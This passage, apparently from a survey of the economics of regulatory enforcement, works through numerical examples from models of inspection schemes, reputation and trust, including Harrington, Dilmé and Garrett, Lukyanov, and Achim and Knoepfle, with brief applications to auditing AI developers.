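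Suppose a firm in the strict group would have to spend 200 per period to comply. Its expected fine is only 150, so it would violate if only this period mattered. But a violator can never leave the strict group. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying 150 in every period forever has a present value of 1,500. For a firm that always violates but starts in the lenient group, the present value is 1,000, because it pays an average of 10 per period until an inspector catches it. Being in the lenient group is therefore worth 500.

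Complying in the strict group gives the firm a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of earning that 500 one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500 = 202.5 today. The firm also avoids an expected fine of 150, so it complies as long as compliance costs no more than 150 + 202.5 = 352.5, more than twice the expected fine. The extra 202.5 is *enforcement leverage*, deterrence that comes from making future inspections depend on the firm's record.

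Leverage depends on both forgiveness and patience. If a firm that passes an inspection has only a 0.1 chance of returning to the lenient group, the limit drops from 352.5 to 172.5, and the firm with a cost of 200 violates in both groups. With a discount factor of 0.5, the limit is only 202.5. Cason and Gangadharan's subjects violated more when the chance of return was low, though their behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts.

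However, the scheme does not make this firm comply in the lenient group, where a violation saves 200 and brings an expected fine of 10. The prospect of moving to the strict group does not deter the firm, because complying there costs 200 per period, the same as in the lenient group. It therefore violates until an inspector catches it, complies until it returns to the lenient group, and then violates again. In each period, 20% of such firms in the lenient group move to the strict one and 45% of those in the strict group move back. The group sizes are stable when about 31% of the firms are in the strict group, so each firm complies about 31% of the time.

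The firms with good standing are then the ones breaking the rule. This looks like the misplaced trust described in the first section, but here the regulator knows that firms in the lenient group break the rule. It tolerates their violations to get firms in the strict group to comply.

Harrington's agency must also commit to its inspection plan, which, as the last section showed, is hard to do. If all firms have a cost of 200, inspectors would find compliance at every firm they visited in the strict group and a violation at every firm they visited in the lenient group. An agency free to choose would send its inspectors to the lenient group, and once firms expected this, a place there would no longer be worth working for. An agency that keeps to the plan may have to explain to the public why it inspects the firms that obey the rule and leaves the others alone.

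### Cheaper versions

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, asked which rules for moving firms between the lenient and strict groups would need the fewest inspections. She noticed that inspections in the lenient group don't make a firm with moderate compliance costs comply. They only move it to the strict group, and a lottery can do that without inspections. In her scheme, the agency never inspects firms in the lenient group. It moves some of them to the strict group at random and returns each one to the lenient group as soon as it passes an inspection.

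The savings can be large. The table applies her analysis to a firm with a compliance cost of 200, a maximum fine of 300 and a discount factor of 0.9. Every scheme in it achieves 31% compliance. For comparison, the last row shows an agency that keeps no records, permanently chooses 31% of firms, and inspects only those.

| Scheme | Chance of inspection, lenient group | Chance of inspection, strict group | Inspections per 100 firms per period |
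|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Gangadharan's numbers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 29 |
| Harrington's scheme at its cheapest | 0.05 | 0.39 | 16 |
| Friesen's random transfers | 0 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Fixed list of firms, no records | 0 | 0.67 | 21 |

Cason and Gangadharan's parameters require more inspections than a scheme that keeps no records. They chose them to give their subjects clear incentives, not to save money, but a regulator that set up two groups without doing the calculation could easily end up with extra inspections too. The cheapest version of Harrington's scheme doesn't fine a first violation at all, because the difference in treatment between the two groups is what motivates the firm.

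Another advantage of random transfer is that an inspector's false positive cannot put a firm in the strict group, and being there does not imply an accusation. An error can still lead to an undeserved fine and delay a firm's return.

With the numbers in the table, Friesen's scheme can achieve at most about 68% compliance. Beyond that, inspections frequent enough to deter violations also release firms from the strict group too quickly, and even sending every firm back after a single period in the lenient group does not offset this. Neither scheme has any advantage if the goal is full compliance. The agency then has to inspect every firm with a probability of 0.67, because a firm that always complies never faces the strict group. Record-based inspection can therefore achieve partial compliance cheaply, but it is a poor fit for rules where a single violation could be a disaster.

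### Unknown costs and permanent punishment

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the agency knowing their costs. The results may not hold when firms differ and the agency is uncertain about their costs.

Leniency towards first offences can reduce compliance, because some firms that an ordinary fine would deter will violate while they are treated leniently. Suppose that complying costs half the firms 50 and the other half 200, and that the agency uses Cason and Gangadharan's numbers. Both kinds of firm violate in the lenient group, where the expected fine is 10, and comply in the strict group. Overall compliance is 31%. If the agency instead spread the same inspections evenly over all firms and fined every violator 300, the expected fine would be 88. The low-cost firms would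 then always comply and the high-cost firms never would, so compliance would be 50%.

Another criticism, which Friesen attributes to Jon Harford and Harrington himself, is that identical firms control pollution by different amounts depending on which group they are in. This usually makes the total clean-up cost higher than necessary. Harford and Harrington still concluded that once a standard is in place, using firms' records is the cheapest way to reach a given level of compliance.

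*Avoiding tax avoidance* (Joseph Greenberg, 1984), an earlier paper on taxation, proposes a harsher design with three groups of taxpayers. Taxpayers in a small group face a reasonable chance of an audit, those in a large group face a small chance, and those in the last group are audited every year. Cheats caught in the small group move to the large one. Taxpayers audited in the large group move to the small group if they were honest, but move permanently to the last group if they cheated.

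That threat keeps patient taxpayers honest in the large group even though audits there are rare. Cheating continues only in the small group, which the authority can make as small as it likes. In equilibrium nobody is in the last group, so the authority spends nothing on carrying out the threat. In theory, the scheme reduces evasion almost to zero on any budget.

The scheme works only if auditors never make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan point out that with false positives every firm eventually ends up in the last group, and the agency has to inspect all of them in every period. The rarer the audits, the longer this takes. Suppose the large group contains 100,000 honest taxpayers, the authority audits 5% of them each year, and one audit in twenty wrongly finds cheating. About 250 people then enter the last group in the first year. After twenty years it holds nearly 4,900 people, and auditing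 them every year costs almost as much as the original 5,000 audits. The flaw could go unnoticed in the budget for years, but the authority can fix it only by letting people leave the last group.

### Other explanations for low fines

Agencies treat repeat offenders more severely. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency fines them more heavily and can label them high-priority violators. But high compliance despite low fines doesn't prove that firms comply because they fear this harsher treatment.

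Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman offered an alternative in 1999, which Heyes summarises in his survey. An agency often deals with the same firm in several areas, such as air and water pollution. Suppose there are two areas, complying costs the firm 15 in each, and the largest possible fine is 10 per area. Punishing every violation then produces no compliance, because the firm would rather pay 20 in fines than 30 to comply. If the agency offers to ignore violations in one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm accepts, because it pays 15 instead of 20. The firm then complies in one of the two areas, and the agency never collects a fine.

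The offer backfires with firms whose costs are below 10 in both areas, because they would have complied in both and now comply in only one. As with Harrington's scheme, the agency needs to know roughly what compliance costs before it can tell whether leniency will help. Both explanations also imply that lawsuits by citizens or environmental groups could make pollution worse. If outsiders can sue over a violation the agency has agreed to overlook, the agency's leniency is worth less to the firm.

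The compliance rates that these models are meant to explain may be too high, since agencies usually count a firm as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early study found that 65% of sources broke the limits at some point, but that they did so only 11% of the time. That second pattern fits firms that move in and out of compliance as Harrington described, but it would also fit firms that mean to comply and sometimes have equipment break down. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to follow individual firms and see whether their violations stop after an inspector catches them and resume once the agency relaxes.

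## Models of reputation: what each side believes about the other

The models in the last section assume that the firm knows how often inspectors come and that the regulator knows roughly what compliance costs the firm. In practice both have to guess, and they revise their guesses as inspection results come in. Game theorists call such a guess the other side's reputation. The guess can be about a hidden type, meaning a lasting trait such as honesty, or about a hidden action, such as whether inspectors are at work this month.

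Players in these models revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weights each explanation by how well it predicted what happened. Suppose that of 100 firms, 50 are honest and never deceive the regulator, while the other 50 are strategic and deceive it half the time. When the regulator inspects them all, every honest firm passes, and so do about 25 of the strategic ones. Of the 75 firms that pass, 50 are honest, so a clean inspection raises the regulator's belief that a firm is honest from 0.5 to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.8.

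If inspectors never make mistakes, one detected deception lowers the regulator's belief that the firm is honest to 0, because honest firms don't deceive. If inspectors wrongly flag 5% of compliant firms, the belief falls to about 0.09 instead. Without an inspection, the regulator learns nothing new about the firm, so the belief doesn't change.

### Why violations fall after a conviction

Violations often fall during a crackdown and stay low for a while after it ends. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman called this lasting effect *residual deterrence*, and its gradual fading "deterrence decay". The basic inspection game can't explain residual deterrence, because if the players simply repeat the one-period equilibrium, past convictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

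Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, explain why violations fall for a time after a conviction by including a cost of starting inspections. An agency new to an industry has to hire specialists and learn how the industry works, which costs more than keeping an existing team going. In their model, a long-lived regulator faces a new firm in each period. Firms differ in how much they gain from a violation, and the regulator values convictions.

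Suppose that inspecting for one period costs a regulator 1, starting up costs another 2, a conviction is worth 10, and only the current period matters. If everyone knows that the regulator was inactive, inspecting breaks even when 30% of firms violate. If everyone knows that it was already active, inspecting breaks even when 10% do. These are also the equilibrium violation rates, so firms violate less often when they believe that the regulator is already inspecting.

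In the main version of the model, firms see only convictions, and a conviction proves that the regulator was inspecting in that period. The table shows what happens after a conviction when the discount factor is 0.9. Firms' gains from escaping detection are assumed to be spread evenly between almost nothing and some maximum, and a firm that is caught loses an amount equal to that maximum.

| Periods since the last conviction | Firms' belief that inspectors are active | Violation rate |
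|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 48.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 9.6% |
| 4 or more | 46.1% | 14.6% |

Right after a conviction, the regulator stops inspecting about half the time. It can't always continue, because then no firm would violate and the inspections would find nothing. If it continues, it catches few firms at first and keeps the team mainly to avoid paying the start-up cost again. Each period without a conviction makes firms slightly more inclined to think the inspectors have left. Because the firms still tempted to violate are nearly indifferent between violating and complying, these small changes in belief affect many of them. By the fourth period, violations are common enough for an inactive regulator to consider restarting inspections. It does so just often enough to hold the belief at 46.1% until the next conviction.

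The violation rate settles at 14.6%, well below 30%, because a regulator that starts quietly and catches nobody still has its team next period, and firms don't know it. Having that team is worth 2, the start-up cost it saves. If the violation rate is v, starting is just worthwhile when

2 = −1 + 10v + (1 − v) × 0.9 × 2,

which gives v = 0.146.

If the regulator has to disclose every inspection, it loses this advantage. The violation rate then alternates between 30% after an inactive period and 10% after an active one. It averages about 21%, compared with 13% when firms see only convictions. Dilmé and Garrett prove that disclosure raises violations whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1, though it can lower them otherwise. But secrecy is of limited use with AI developers, because there are only a few large ones and each knows whether auditors have visited it.

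A higher start-up cost makes residual deterrence last longer, but it also raises the violation rate afterward. When inspections are frequent, the second effect is larger, so reducing the start-up cost lowers violations overall. A long quiet period after a conviction may therefore mean that the agency is slow to act.

Firms might instead overreact to recent news while the real risk stays the same. Convictions should then become rarer after a conviction, because fewer firms violate. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, inspections do become more frequent, so convictions can become rarer or more common. An increase in convictions would therefore be evidence against overreaction, but a decrease would be consistent with both explanations. In the example above, the chance of a conviction falls from 6.7% to 1.2% per period.

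Dilmé and Garrett cite a police crackdown in the Georgetown area, where arrests and fines rose sharply over six months while crime fell modestly. Residents still thought the risk of being caught was high at least a month after the crackdown ended. The arrests show that the police were more active, so this fear was at least partly justified at first. The fear that remained afterwards could have been either mistaken or reasonable. Studies of fines against companies, covered in a later section, provide better evidence on firms.

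### A regulator that only wants to prevent harm

A regulator that values convictions always has some reason to inspect. If every firm broke the rules, starting an inspection in the example would subtract 3 from the regulator's payoff and add 10. Dilmé and Garrett also consider a regulator that cares only about reducing violations. This regulator inspects only if a conviction will make later firms behave better.

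Whether a conviction deters other firms depends on what they expect the regulator to do next. If the regulator is patient enough, one equilibrium has the same cycle of conviction, deterrence and decay as before. In another, which Dilmé and Garrett call a "crime wave", every firm violates and the regulator never inspects. If the regulator did catch a firm, the others would expect it to stop inspecting again immediately and would go on violating, so it has no reason to pay for the inspection. Compliance can therefore be low even when the regulator wants it and has the means to punish violations.

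The second section showed that an agency rewarded only for catching violations may prefer to let firms commit them. Here, some reward for catching violations prevents the worst outcome. An agency that credits its staff for both convictions and reducing harm might avoid both problems, though the right balance depends on its costs.

### A reputation for toughness

Firms in *Residual Deterrence* are unsure what the regulator is doing now, whereas *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021) models firms that are unsure what kind of regulator they face. A tough regulator always audits carefully. A strategic one does so only when that benefits it, but it can imitate a tough one for as long as it likes.

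In one example, a careful audit detects three-quarters of violations and a lazy one detects none. Under the example's payoffs, an undetected violation gains the firm twice what it loses if caught, so the firm complies only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. It must therefore believe that the probability of a careful audit is at least 8/9.

Suppose firms start with a belief of 0.5 that the regulator is tough. A strategic regulator then audits carefully about 78% of the time. Because this is so close to what a tough regulator does, a detected violation raises the belief only to 0.56. Five detections in a row raise it to 0.90, just past the threshold. An undetected violation lowers it by a quarter.

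Once the belief passes the threshold, every firm complies. Auditors then have nothing to detect, so firms learn nothing new and the belief doesn't change. A strategic regulator can stop auditing carefully without anyone finding out. Özdoğan and Barlo prove that if a patient regulator faces a series of firms that each care only about the current period, every equilibrium eventually leads to lasting compliance. The regulator spends resources only while building its reputation.

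The bluff survives because a short-sighted firm that tested it would take a risk, and only later firms could use the result. Even if a few firms break the rules by mistake, the others see only that nobody was caught, which is also what they would see if everyone had complied.

A patient firm that deals with the same regulator for years can learn from whether its own violations are caught. Suppose it is 95% sure that the regulator is tough, and it violates once without being caught. A tough regulator would miss the violation a quarter of the time, and one that has stopped auditing carefully would always miss it. The firm's belief that the regulator is tough falls to 83%, which is below the threshold. The regulator doesn't know about the violation, so it can't tell that the firm has become less sure and that careful audits are needed again.

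Özdoğan and Barlo show that if a firm keeps trying occasional violations, however rare, and both sides are patient enough, there is no equilibrium in which the firm otherwise complies permanently. Their proof depends on these occasional violations, and they leave open whether a high enough reputation could keep a patient firm from ever starting them.

A large AI company resembles the patient firm because it expects to deal with the same officials for years. It can run small tests, such as filing a thin report, and remember which ones drew no response. A developer that is running out of money or racing a rival to release a model may care little about next year's audits and behave more like a short-sighted firm.

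In the last section, patient firms were easier to regulate because they had a good record to protect. The regulator kept inspecting, so a firm that tested it would eventually be caught. Here patience is a problem because the audits have stopped, and a patient firm can test whether the regulator is still tough. A regulator of large developers therefore can't rely on its past toughness for long. It needs to keep auditing carefully even when it expects to find nothing, and that kind of commitment is hard to keep, as discussed in the second section.

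Firms may also learn from each other's tests of a regulator. In *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, Chen, Du and colleagues model two periods in which firms use misconduct to find out how strict a regulator is. Letting firms see each other's cases encourages misconduct if the regulator cares strongly about its reputation for toughness, but deters misconduct if it cares less.

### Two reputations at once

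Regulators and firms form beliefs about each other at the same time. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, tracks both sides' beliefs. The regulator's belief that the firm is honest changes as in the example at the start of this section. The firm forms a belief about whether the regulator is vigilant, meaning that it inspects in every period. Everyone can see whether an inspection takes place and what it finds.

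The regulator's reputation is much easier to lose than the firm's. If strategic regulators inspect half the time, an inspection raises the firm's belief that the regulator is vigilant from 0.5 to 0.67. One period without an inspection lowers it to 0, because a vigilant regulator always inspects. The regulator's belief that the firm is honest doesn't change in that period. This is an extreme case, since few real agencies could inspect every firm every period. But even under a less demanding definition of vigilance, a missed inspection would count against the regulator.

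Lukyanov concludes that inspections become less frequent as a firm establishes its honesty. The payoffs from the second section show why this is plausible for a regulator that looks only at the current period. An inspection cost 2 and catching a violation was worth 8, so inspecting is worthwhile only if a violation is at least 25% likely. If the regulator's belief that the firm is honest starts at 0.5, and strategic firms deceive half the time, the chance of a violation is exactly 25%. After one clean inspection the belief rises to 0.67, and strategic firms would have to deceive three-quarters of the time to make another inspection worthwhile. If they do and the firm passes again, the belief rises to 0.89. From then on, even if strategic firms always deceived, the chance of a violation would be only 11%, so the regulator stops inspecting.

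A strategic firm that gets this far can deceive the regulator and keep its good reputation, because no inspection will reveal the deception. Achim and Knoepfle's model also produces this misplaced trust, which was described in the first section.

Lukyanov's formal argument for the decline is weaker than this arithmetic. In that model, the regulator gains nothing directly from catching a deception and inspects only to improve its later payoffs. In one step of the proof, inspection also becomes more attractive as the regulator's belief in honesty rises, which would make inspections more frequent.

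### Suspension instead of termination

In the basic version of Lukyanov's model, a detected deception ends the relationship. Regulators rarely want to end it, especially if the finding might be a false positive. Lukyanov argues that a finite punishment can replace termination. The regulator inspects in every period for a fixed time, during which the firm gains nothing, and then the relationship resumes.

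To see whether this works, let B be the firm's gain from one deception, p the chance of an inspection, δ the discount factor and V the value to the firm of carrying on after a clean inspection. If no inspection takes place, the firm has the same future whether or not it deceived, so that case drops out of the comparison. Deceiving gains the firm B now and costs it V in the next period if an inspector comes. The firm is therefore indifferent when

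B = δ × p × V.

This condition follows from Lukyanov's equation for the firm's payoff. But the paper uses a different condition, which subtracts from V the value of carrying on after a period without an inspection. That would be correct if a firm caught deceiving carried on as it would after such a period. Under termination the firm loses more than that, so the paper's condition overstates how often the regulator must inspect to deter deception.

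The proof that a finite punishment has exactly the same effect as termination relies on the second condition, so the equivalence does not follow. But if termination would be more than strong enough to deter the firm, a long enough finite punishment will deter it too. A firm facing a punishment of T periods keeps a fraction δᵀ of the value it will have when the relationship resumes, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, that fraction is 35% for a ten-period punishment and 12% for a twenty-period one.

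### When no inspector comes

A firm that hasn't seen an inspector for a while may suspect that the regulator is unwilling or unable to inspect. AI developers have some reason to suspect that it is unable, since qualified outside evaluators are scarce. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies how this doubt affects compliance.

In the paper's main example, a regulator with working capacity completes an audit in 80% of periods if it tries hard, while a constrained one does so in only 2%. The firm initially considers the two equally likely, so it expects an audit with 41% probability. A probability of at least 22% is needed to deter a firm that considers only the current period.

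Suppose one period passes without an audit. A constrained regulator fails to audit in 98% of periods and a working one in 20%, so the firm's belief that it faces a constrained regulator rises from 50% to 83%. The audit probability it expects falls to 15%, then to 5% after a second missed audit. The regulator's capacity hasn't changed, and a working regulator may still be doing all it can. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. The firm violates because it doubts that the regulator can audit, and greater effort by the regulator doesn't change that belief unless an audit takes place.

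How quickly this happens is uncertain. A patient firm might still comply at 15%, because a detected violation ends the relationship and the firm forfeits all later gains. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is certain to violate only when it expects an audit less than about 9% of the time. Missed audits also reveal less if the firm thinks that a working regulator wasn't trying hard. Lukyanov's proof guarantees that the firm violates and a working regulator tries its hardest in every equilibrium only after 575 missed audits in a row. The trap is therefore possible, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how often it occurs.

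A completed audit restores much of the firm's lost confidence in the regulator. After a single missed period, an audit lowers the firm's belief that the regulator is constrained from 83% to 11%, and the expected audit rate under full effort rises to 71%. A clean audit also improves the firm's own reputation for compliance, which can weaken the regulator's reason to keep trying hard.

Lukyanov also compares regulators that have the same average capacity but differ in how bad their worst case is. Suppose the constrained regulator could complete 12% of audits instead of 2%, and the working one 70% instead of 80%. The firm would again expect an audit 41% of the time at first. After one missed audit, it would still expect one 27% of the time, which is enough to deter it. An agency with limited money may therefore do better to ensure that some audits always take place, for example by sharing staff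 with other agencies, than to increase how many it can do in a good year.

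## Models in which distrust sustains itself

In Lukyanov's capacity trap, one completed audit restores most of the firm's confidence in the regulator. Distrust is harder to end when it leaves the regulator no reason to audit. This happens in Dilmé and Garrett's crime wave, where the regulator never inspects because no conviction would change what firms do, and in the low-trust region of Achim and Knoepfle's model, where the regulator neither approves the firm nor inspects it.

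### How trust decays between inspections

In the model, a firm is either up to standard or below it, and stays that way until a shock arrives. For a factory, a shock might be a new manager or a worn-out machine. Shocks come at random, λ times a year on average. After a shock, the firm is up to standard if it was making full effort when the shock arrived, and below standard if it was making no effort. The regulator can find out whether the firm is up to standard only by paying for an inspection.

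The regulator can't impose fines and can only approve the firm or withhold approval. It gains H a year from approving a firm that is up to standard and loses L a year from approving one that is not. Trust is the probability the regulator assigns to the firm being up to standard, and the regulator approves when trust is above L/(H + L). If H is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is 0.75. The regulator can't commit to a harsher rule, so it approves above the threshold whatever it threatened before, much as aid donors tend to keep paying governments that break the conditions of the aid.

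If p is trust and η is the effort the regulator believes the firm is making, on a scale from 0 to 1, trust changes at the rate

dp/dt = λ(η − p).

A clean inspection puts trust at 1. If the firm then makes no effort, trust after t years is e^(−λt), the chance that no shock has arrived. With λ at 0.5, or one shock every two years, trust falls to 0.75 after 0.575 years, so approval lapses after about seven months unless the regulator inspects again. If a firm fails an inspection and then makes full effort, trust rises from 0 as 1 − e^(−λt).

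| Shocks per year (λ) | Fall from 1 to 0.75 with no effort | Rise from 0 to 0.75 with full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| 12 | 9 days | 6 weeks |

Rebuilding trust takes almost five times as long as losing it, because the threshold is much closer to 1 than to 0. Faster change shortens both times. The last row is closest to the fast-changing AI systems described in the first section.

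The model also assumes that the regulator can't tell from experience whether it was right to approve. This assumption fits a company that buys from a distant supplier and never sees the working conditions. If violations soon caused visible accidents, the regulator would learn about them without inspecting, and trust would depend less on inspections.

### When an inspection is worth paying for

An inspection is useful only if its result might change the regulator's decision. Whatever an inspection finds, a regulator that is almost sure the firm is sound will approve it, and one that is almost sure it is unsound will refuse. So the regulator inspects only when its trust is between these extremes.

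Suppose the regulator gains 1 from a year of approving a sound firm, and an inspection costs 0.1. The yearly discount factor is about 0.9, λ is 0.5, and approval is worth three times the cost of full effort to the firm. Achim and Knoepfle's equations then allow an equilibrium with these three regions.

| Region | Trust | Regulator | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | Above 0.84 | Approves without inspecting | Makes no effort |
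| Oversight | 0.78 to 0.84 | Approves and inspects at random | Makes partial effort |
| Blind distrust | Below 0.52 | Neither approves nor inspects | Makes full effort |

Trust never stays between 0.52 and 0.78, because an inspection moves it to 0 or 1 first.

After a clean inspection, blind trust lasts about four months. The firm makes no effort during this time because the next inspection is too far away. Effort becomes more worthwhile as an inspection approaches, so if it were worthwhile early in this period, it would be even more worthwhile later. But then trust would rise and the inspection would never come, so the firm would have no reason to work.

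Once trust falls to 0.84, the two sides play something like the one-period game from the second section. The regulator inspects at random, about once every four years, which is enough because losing approval is so costly to the firm. The firm works just hard enough to keep the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and about one in five inspections finds it below standard.

As evidence of such breaks between inspections, Achim and Knoepfle note that the US workplace-safety agency requires at least two years between inspections of the same firm. This is only weak support, because an agency short of inspectors might adopt that rule whatever it believed about firms.

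### After a failed inspection

A failed inspection reduces trust to 0, and what happens next depends on what each side expects. If the regulator expects no effort, it has no reason to pay for another inspection, since the firm will still be below standard. If the firm expects no inspection, it would spend money on effort and gain nothing. Both expectations are then correct, and the relationship ends permanently, which Achim and Knoepfle call a breakdown.

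The same firm and regulator could also recover. The firm works at full effort without approval, and trust rises as the regulator becomes more confident that a shock has fixed what was wrong with the firm. In the example, trust reaches 0.52 after about 18 months, and the regulator then inspects at a time both sides could predict. The firm has a 52% chance of passing, which would restore trust to 1. If it fails, the process starts again. On average, regaining approval takes 2.8 years and almost two inspections.

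At high trust, the two sides' interests are opposed, and the regulator has more reason to inspect if it thinks the firm has been idle. At low trust, only good news would change the regulator's decision, so it has more reason to inspect if it thinks the firm has been working. The firm in turn has more reason to work if it expects an inspection. At low trust, the firm may therefore work and the regulator inspect because each expects the other to, or both may hold back because each expects the other to hold back. The costs and payoffs do not determine which of these outcomes occurs.

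Breakdown lets the regulator inspect less often. Because the firm loses everything after a single failure, an inspection about once every 15 years is enough during the oversight phase, compared with once every four years if the firm can recover. But the regulator still does worse overall. Just after a clean inspection, the relationship is worth 0.71 to it if failure means breakdown and 1.58 if the firm can recover, where 1 is the gain from a year of approving a sound firm. Achim and Knoepfle prove that the regulator never prefers breakdown when both outcomes are possible.

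Recovery also requires a firm that values approval highly, because the firm must work for a long time before it gets any reward. In the example, approval must be worth about 2.1 times the cost of effort. If approval is worth only 1.5 times that cost, the firm will make some effort to keep it but none to win it back.

Aid to Pakistan and Kenya has followed something like the recovery path. Achim and Knoepfle cite accounts in which donors froze funds because of rising corruption, then resumed funding after the governments carried out reforms. Donors may have had other reasons to resume, so these cases show only that such cycles occur.

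### Can inspections be too cheap?

Achim and Knoepfle also claim that making inspections cheaper can destroy the firm's incentive to work. Part of the reward for passing an inspection is a period of approval during which nobody checks. If inspections are cheap, the regulator returns sooner, so the reward shrinks.

Suppose approval is worth only 1.15 times the cost of full effort. If an inspection costs 0.1, there is still an equilibrium in which the firm makes some effort, though it gives up after a failure. If the inspection cost falls below about 0.02, the period of blind trust shrinks from four months to two and this equilibrium disappears. The firm then never works, and the regulator inspects every couple of months until it finds the firm below standard.

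In the example, the firm whose approval is worth 1.15 times the cost of effort wouldn't work under constant observation, because that would require approval to be worth at least 1.2 times the cost. It works only because it will sometimes keep its approval when it no longer deserves it. Achim and Knoepfle say at the outset that they want to exclude firms that wouldn't work even under constant observation. For the remaining firms, their equations imply that cheaper inspections don't remove the equilibrium with effort. Cheaper inspections also lower the value of approval needed for recovery from 2.1 times the cost of effort towards 1.2, so the result is a poor argument for keeping inspections expensive.

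### Letting the firm say when it is ready

Recovery is slow partly because the regulator inspects on a fixed date without knowing whether the firm has improved. Achim and Knoepfle show that if the firm knows its own condition, letting it report that condition to the regulator helps, even without proof, provided inspections are cheap enough and the firm values approval enough. After a failure, the firm works at full effort, and trust stays at 0 until the firm reports an improvement. The regulator then inspects at once.

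Some reports have to be false, because if every report were true, the regulator would approve without inspecting, and the firm would then report an improvement whether or not there was one. In the example, about 22% of reports are false, which is just enough to make inspection worthwhile. A false report gains the firm nothing, since the inspector exposes it immediately.

With these reports, the average time to regain approval falls from 2.8 to 2 years, and the number of inspections needed falls from 1.9 to 1.3. The relationship's value to the regulator after a clean inspection rises from 1.58 to 1.96. Reports also make recovery possible for firms that value approval less, because a firm that improves no longer has to wait for a fixed date. In the example, valuing approval at 1.2 times the cost of effort is enough.

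When trust is high, the regulator learns nothing from the same messages, because a firm that already has approval wants to avoid inspectors and would send whatever message kept them away.

A firm or government that has lost trust could also offer inspectors access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models international agreements on AI, suggests that a party caught breaking one could accept more transparency and more intrusive inspections for a time. It also notes that inspectors who find one secret data centre will wonder how many others they have missed. Achim and Knoepfle's model leaves out this difficulty. Its inspections reveal everything, so a single clean result restores full trust, but a real offender might have to pass several inspections.

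### Fines and a schedule that both sides can see

An earlier model by the same two economists, in *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), has a much better outcome. In that model, the regulator can impose fines and each side can react to the other's past actions. In the model with blind distrust, behaviour depends only on the current level of trust, so a regulator that skips an inspection faces no retaliation.

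In the earlier model, the firm can fall out of compliance even at full effort. It knows when this happens and reports its condition to the regulator. While it reports compliance, it pays no fines and the regulator inspects at fixed intervals. When it admits a violation, it pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it is back in compliance, and the regulator doesn't inspect in the meantime. The firm pays the largest possible fine if an inspector catches it in a false report.

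Suppose the firm can lose at most 50 times the yearly cost of effort, full effort keeps it compliant after nine shocks out of ten, and the discount factor and λ are unchanged. The regulator then inspects every 4.6 years. The lump sum for admitting a violation starts near 0 just after an inspection and rises to about 32 times the yearly cost of effort just before the next. If it didn't rise, a firm in violation would keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the inspector came.

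The firm works at full effort and always tells the truth, so the regulator knows what every inspection will find. The regulator inspects anyway because the firm is watching it too. If a scheduled inspection doesn't take place, the firm concludes that the regulator has stopped paying attention, so it stops working and leaves. That would leave the regulator worse off than inspecting would, so the firm's suspicion keeps the regulator inspecting even without a commitment to do so.

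This arrangement requires a predictable schedule. If inspections are random, the firm can't tell whether the regulator skipped one or none was due, so it can't punish the regulator for skipping. But a predictable schedule is expensive when conditions change quickly. A firm that knows the date can slack off and fix problems just before it, so the regulator has to inspect more often. With 12 shocks a year instead of 0.5, the interval between inspections shrinks from 4.6 years to about five months, and the cost of inspections grows without limit as the shock rate λ rises further.

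A regulator that could commit to visiting at random would need far fewer visits. In the example, one visit every 27.5 years on average would be enough with 0.5 shocks a year, and one every 35 years with 12 shocks a year. These figures depend on an enormous maximum fine.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to get closer to that commitment. One is to have one body decide when to inspect and another bear the cost. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that decides saves nothing by skipping one. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does in a database that listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in one year. Any firm can then check that the regulator is still active. This is less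 useful with only a handful of large AI developers, because a fixed share might mean a single inspection.

The result shows that the highest attainable compliance is possible without commitment, but not that two suspicious parties would reach it. Achim and Knoepfle looked for the best equilibrium for the regulator and assumed that a breakdown would be worse for the regulator than carrying out all the inspections. If the regulator didn't much mind the firm giving up, the firm's threat to do so wouldn't influence it.

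### More violators than the regulator can punish

Low compliance can also persist when the regulator is willing to act and everyone knows what it can do. Suppose ten firms each gain 1 by violating a rule and the fine is 3. The regulator sees every violation but has the staff to punish only two firms per period. If more than two violate, it punishes two of them at random.

| Firms violating | Chance of punishment for each | Expected fine | Does violating pay? |
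|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 7 | 29% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 33% | 1 | Breaks even |
| 5 | 40% | 1.2 | No |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | No |

If all ten firms violate, each gains 1 and expects to pay 0.6 in fines, so none has a reason to stop. A firm that violated alone would pay 3 for certain, so if all ten comply, they will keep complying. Universal violation and universal compliance are therefore both equilibria with the same firms, fine and staff. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

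This is also a capacity trap, though it differs from Lukyanov's, in which firms are unsure what the regulator can do. There, a long quiet relationship can be a bad sign, because a firm that has cheated for years and is still in business probably has a weak regulator. A strong one would have caught it. But Lukyanov finds that cheating firms with weak regulators need not become a larger share of all survivors, because firms that always comply survive too.

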